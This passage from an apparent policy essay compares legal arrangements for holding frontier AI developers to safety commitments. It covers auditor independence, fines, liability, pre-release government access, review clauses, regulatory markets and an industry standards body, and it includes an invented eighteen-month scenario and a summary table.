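An independent body can leave some of the checking to auditors. The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and a new nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is working on how such audits should be done, according to Gallagher. But an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it.

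*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured how much this matters. Factories there had to have their pollution audited each year, and normally chose and paid the auditor. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of several hundred factories. The regulator assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements.

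Under the normal system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. The reformed system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. AI audits are also harder to recheck, because an auditor often has to judge whether a safeguard is adequate instead of reading a number off an instrument.

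The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require each of the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation to assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A Commerce Department official would license and oversee these organisations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026). The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether the organisations remained independent of the labs.

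Those checks might catch a compromised auditor, but if each developer chooses its own auditor, the incentive that distorted the audits in Gujarat would remain. The licensing official could reduce that incentive by assigning auditors and paying them from pooled fees.

An audit also needs consequences. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed included common measurement standards and a duty to fix the problems testers find.

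### Fines and liability

The proposed fines for AI companies vary widely. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* gives the minimum fine in a July bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers an earlier bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The last column compares each fine with the revenue of a lab that earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day.

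| Law or bill | Fine | Compared with the lab's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (law) | Up to $1 million per violation | 2% of one day's |
| Warner's July 2026 bill | At least $100,000 a day | 0.2% of each day's |
| Hawley's 2025 bill | At least $1 million a day | 2% of each day's |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Up to $1 million per violation per day | 2% of each day's |
| EU AI Act (law) | Up to 3% of annual turnover | 11 days' |

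At $1 million a day, a single violation would have to last 600 days to cost this lab as much as the maximum European fine. A fixed sum also deters a company less as it grows, while a percentage rises with the company's size without new legislation. But Warner's and Hawley's figures are minimums, so the actual penalty could be much larger.

Liability lets people who have been harmed sue for compensation. It stays current because a court can judge whether a company took reasonable care by the standards of the time, so legislators do not need to list the right safeguards in advance. In October 2026 a House Democrat published a draft to make such lawsuits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

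Compensation usually comes years after the harm, which makes it a weak deterrent for a company with a short time horizon. The deterrent is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion makes a release that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. Compulsory insurance would help by making the company pay for some of the risk before an accident, but insurers would have little data for setting prices.

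Senators have also considered a duty that applies before anyone is harmed. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. This would keep the flexibility of liability and add an earlier check, although companies could justifiably worry about what a particular secretary would consider reasonable.

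### A minimum period of government access

Warner has proposed two bills that would guarantee government testers time with a model before its release. Such access is currently voluntary under Trump's Executive Order 14409, which lets companies offer a model for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before its planned release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

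Warner's July bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. The agency could offer guidance, but it could not stop the release or order a company to fix anything.

The second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and lengthen the access period to 45 days. It would also require companies to report safety incidents within 30 days or 72 hours, depending on the incident. State laws already set similar deadlines. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

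On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the second bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). The failed request is weak evidence of how a majority would have voted.

Other legislation had no better prospects that day. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. Trump and the six companies signed their voluntary accord the same day, and House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

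Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing the bill. The Senate had taken no reported action on it by early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help a new version of the bill, but Trump could still veto it.

In 45 days, testers could run question sets, try to get around a model's safeguards and check a company's claims, but they could not repeat Active Site's trial with novices, in which the laboratory work alone took eight weeks. For OpenAI, 45 days is more than half the average interval between flagship releases. At their recent pace, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together release at least ten flagship models a year, so a board would be reviewing at least one of them most of the time, and often two.

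A shortage of staff could therefore turn the access period into a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this objection to a similar plan for compulsory tests by CAISI. Under that plan, the testers could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if they had not finished by the deadline.

The testers might still find something that embarrassed a company into waiting, and officials would be better prepared for what the model could do. A board that could extend the period when it found a specific danger would have more influence, but it would also have a reason to extend it whenever it was short of staff. Congress could limit this by requiring the board to publish its reasons and letting a court review them.

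### Review clauses

A review clause requires or permits a rule to change at set times or after set events. California's SB 53 has a mild one. The state's technology department may advise legislators on redefining which companies the law covers as the technology changes, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature doesn't have to act on it.

Review clauses can also apply to companies. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which led to the FRONTIER Act a month later. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would require developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and publish any important change within 30 days. A company could still weaken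 its framework, but it would be harder to do so without the public noticing.

A duty to review a rule does little if nobody enforces it. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency set a limit on lead in outdoor air, which the law required it to review every five years. The agency left the limit unchanged until 2008, when it cut it by 90% after campaigners had sued and a court had ordered it to finish a review. The court could do this because the law set a deadline and let citizens sue when the agency missed it.

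The effect of a review also depends on what happens if politicians can't agree. An ordinary review clause leaves the old rule in place, while a sunset clause lets it expire. The 1994 US ban on some semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year sunset clause, so Congress could let it lapse in 2004 without voting to repeal it. Sunset clauses therefore help to remove outdated rules, but they also let opponents end a useful rule by blocking its renewal.

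Sunset clauses may be better suited to provisions that limit future regulation. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the federal rules turned out to be too weak, states could regulate again after three years without waiting for Congress to act.

Legislators can also make a rule easier to tighten than to loosen. The Montreal Protocol allows rapid tightening by majority vote, and British ministers must obtain the Climate Change Committee's advice before loosening a carbon budget. But a mistake could become permanent. Anthropic's early biology filter for Fable 5 blocked many harmless questions. A rule that let companies add filters quickly but required a long procedure to relax them would have kept scientists waiting. A fixed time limit for deciding on requests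 to loosen a rule would shorten such delays.

### Technical standards written by an agency

Congress could put the aim of a rule in a statute and leave an agency to write the tests. If all the new models passed a test, the agency could replace it without a vote in Congress. Sen. Mark Warner's July bill does something like this for the definition of a frontier model. It covers any model that performs, or "could be modified to" perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A board would reassess what counts as a frontier model.

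This definition should stay current longer than Hawley's, which depends on the computing power used in training. But it is less predictable, because a developer may not know whether a model is covered until the model is finished. The developer might then dispute the board's decision in court. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would need to state the board's powers plainly.

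Agencies can be slow too. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law that requires companies in critical industries to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still had not settled on a definition of the incidents they must report. If an AI agency took as long to set its first standard, OpenAI would release more than a dozen flagship models before the standard was ready.

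A standard written before anyone understands the problem may direct money and attention to the wrong tests. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, written for heavy steam engines, required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle carrying a red flag. Parliament didn't remove most such restrictions for lighter vehicles until 1896, about a decade after the first petrol cars. An agency can limit the damage by starting with duties that will be useful whatever it later learns, such as reporting incidents and keeping records, then adding specific safeguards as the evidence improves.

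### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give the technical work to private bodies instead. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose a system with three levels:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators develop methods for achieving those outcomes, and the government licenses the ones whose methods it accepts.
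3. AI companies must each buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules.

The private regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper and better methods, and the government could fine or close any regulator whose customers missed the required outcomes. A company could switch regulators but would always need one. Hadfield and Clark expect this system to be faster than ordinary regulation because a private body can hire specialists at market salaries and change its methods without public rule-making.

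A regulator could also attract customers by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the threat of losing its licence is supposed to keep a regulator from being lenient, but that depends on the government noticing bad results.

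The government might not notice that a private regulator is failing to prevent rare disasters. Suppose the government will accept one serious accident per 1,000 years of a lab's operation, but the ten labs under a careless regulator have accidents at ten times that rate, or a 1 percent chance each per year. After five years, that regulator has a 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, chance of a spotless record. A regulator that met the target exactly would have a 95 percent chance, so the government would find it difficult to tell the two apart until after a disaster.

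Near misses would provide more data. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident in four ways, three of which do not require harm. The bill would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting one, down from 15 days in the June draft. If a private regulator's customers reported far more near misses than other labs, the government could investigate before a serious accident. However, labs that looked harder for problems would also report more near misses.

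The FRONTIER Act comes close to a regulatory market, because the government would license private bodies to judge whether companies meet a general aim. But those bodies would assess each developer's own safety framework instead of writing rules for the developer to follow. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the bill, which may make it easier to pass. OpenAI may sincerely want outside checks, or it may expect that they would not be too demanding.

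### Hassabis's proposal for an industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a US-led standards body to test frontier models. He modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and wanted its methods to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to Rubio-Licht.

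FINRA is a private nonprofit organisation, funded by its members' fees, that regulates US stockbrokers. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel firms that break the rules. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public has to join, so a firm cannot escape the rules by resigning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

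An AI body without similar backing would be closer to the White House accord, since a member could leave when a test delayed an important model. Compulsory membership would require Congress to pass a statute, which it has found difficult, and might also raise constitutional questions. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised.

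The main political objection is that the industry would control its own regulator. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking that "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further than federal law. According to Newsweek, Representative Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, argued more broadly that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who pass them.

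Government agencies also risk capture, and ARI's preferred approach would not remove that risk. The labs employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so any regulator will need to consult the labs and may hire from them. An industry body would at least have that expertise from the start. If one body proposes standards and another approves them, as FINRA and the SEC do, companies can contribute their knowledge without making the final decision. US accounting, which Gallagher recommends as a model, works similarly.

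Elon Musk suggested a different check in September, calling on US and Chinese labs to test one another's models before release. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to report them, but also an incentive to exaggerate them. Few labs would want to show an unreleased model to their closest rival.

### An invented design over eighteen months

Suppose a US law combines several of these arrangements. It creates an AI safety board with five members on staggered terms, funded by lab fees. The law aims to stop labs from releasing any model that greatly helps novices make biological weapons unless strong safeguards are in place. The board chooses the tests, starting with a biology exam, and requires safeguards for any model that scores 70 or more.

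Labs must give the board access to each flagship model 45 days before release. The board assigns auditors to check the safeguards, and it can delay a model for up to 60 more days or fine a lab 3 percent of its annual revenue. At least three members must vote on any decision. The board can tighten a standard with 60 days' notice, but must publish advice from outside scientists before loosening one.

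In month 3, a lab submits Model A, which scores 62. The lab wants to release it within a week but waits the full 45 days while the board confirms the score. No extra safeguards are needed.

In month 9, a new president who campaigned against the law takes office. The president can't cancel the law by executive order, and the board's fees protect its budget. Two members' terms have ended and the president leaves their seats empty, but the three remaining members can still act.

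In month 12, the same lab submits Model B, which scores 74. An auditor finds that the lab's filters miss many dangerous requests in languages other than English. The 45 days run out before the lab fixes the problem, so the board uses its power to delay the release. The lab repairs the filters and releases Model B three weeks late. The commitment has held despite a hostile president and an impatient company. However, the law does not cover internal use, and the lab's staff had been using Model B for two months before the board saw it.

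If one of the three members resigns in month 14, the board can no longer make decisions. Similarly, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 until March 2022.

In month 16, researchers publish a laboratory trial that they began before the law passed. The model they tested is older than Model A and scored only 55 on the exam, yet novices with access to it completed the tasks twice as often as novices without it. The results come too late to affect that model's release, but they show that the threshold of 70 is too high. The board's staff recommend lowering it to 50, but nobody has the authority to approve the change.

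In month 18, after the usual 45 days, another lab publishes the weights of Model C, which is legal under the old threshold because the model scores 58. If the board later regains its third member and lowers the threshold, nobody can recall Model C, but the first lab can add filters to Model A within weeks because it runs the model on its own computers.

The design fails mainly because the rules can't change while a board seat is empty. The law could let members stay until their successors arrive, or make a staff recommendation take effect automatically unless the board rejects it within 60 days. Automatic changes would give unelected staff more power and might sometimes impose a needless rule. Even then, changing the threshold 60 days after the trial would have been too late for Model C, so the law would also need a longer wait or a lower threshold for models with public weights.

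The table below applies the four questions to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can cancel it | How fast it can change | Who checks | What happens on breach | Tried for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agency | The legislature | Weeks to months, within its legal powers | The agency; courts and legislators check it | Orders or fines, if the law allows | Proposal; existing test centers lack independence |
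| Future generations commissioner | The legislature, sometimes by leaving the post empty | At once, since it mainly gives advice | The commissioner | Public criticism | No |
| External auditors | The company, unless a law requires them | With each audit | The auditor | None without a further penalty | Voluntary audits starting; compulsory ones proposed |
| Fines | The legislature | Slowly, unless tied to revenue | A regulator or prosecutor | Payment | Yes, in EU and state law |
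| Liability | The legislature or the courts | Case by case, usually over years | Courts, after harm | Compensation | Existing law applies; stronger duties proposed |
| Minimum government access | The legislature | Slowly for the period, quickly for the tests | Government testers | Fines; a delay only if the law allows | Voluntary in the US; compulsory period proposed |
| Review clause | The legislature | At set dates or after set events | Legislators, or courts if citizens can sue | Often nothing | Yes, in weak forms |
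| Agency-written standards | The agency or the legislature | Months to years | The agency | Fines or a ban on sale | Partly, in the EU |
| Regulatory market | The legislature | Quickly for methods, slowly for aims | Licensed private regulators | Fines; loss of a regulator's licence | Proposal; FRONTIER Act comes close |
| Industry standards body | Its members, or the legislature if membership is compulsory | Probably weeks to months | The body, ideally with a government overseer | Fines or expulsion, if members cannot simply leave | Proposal |
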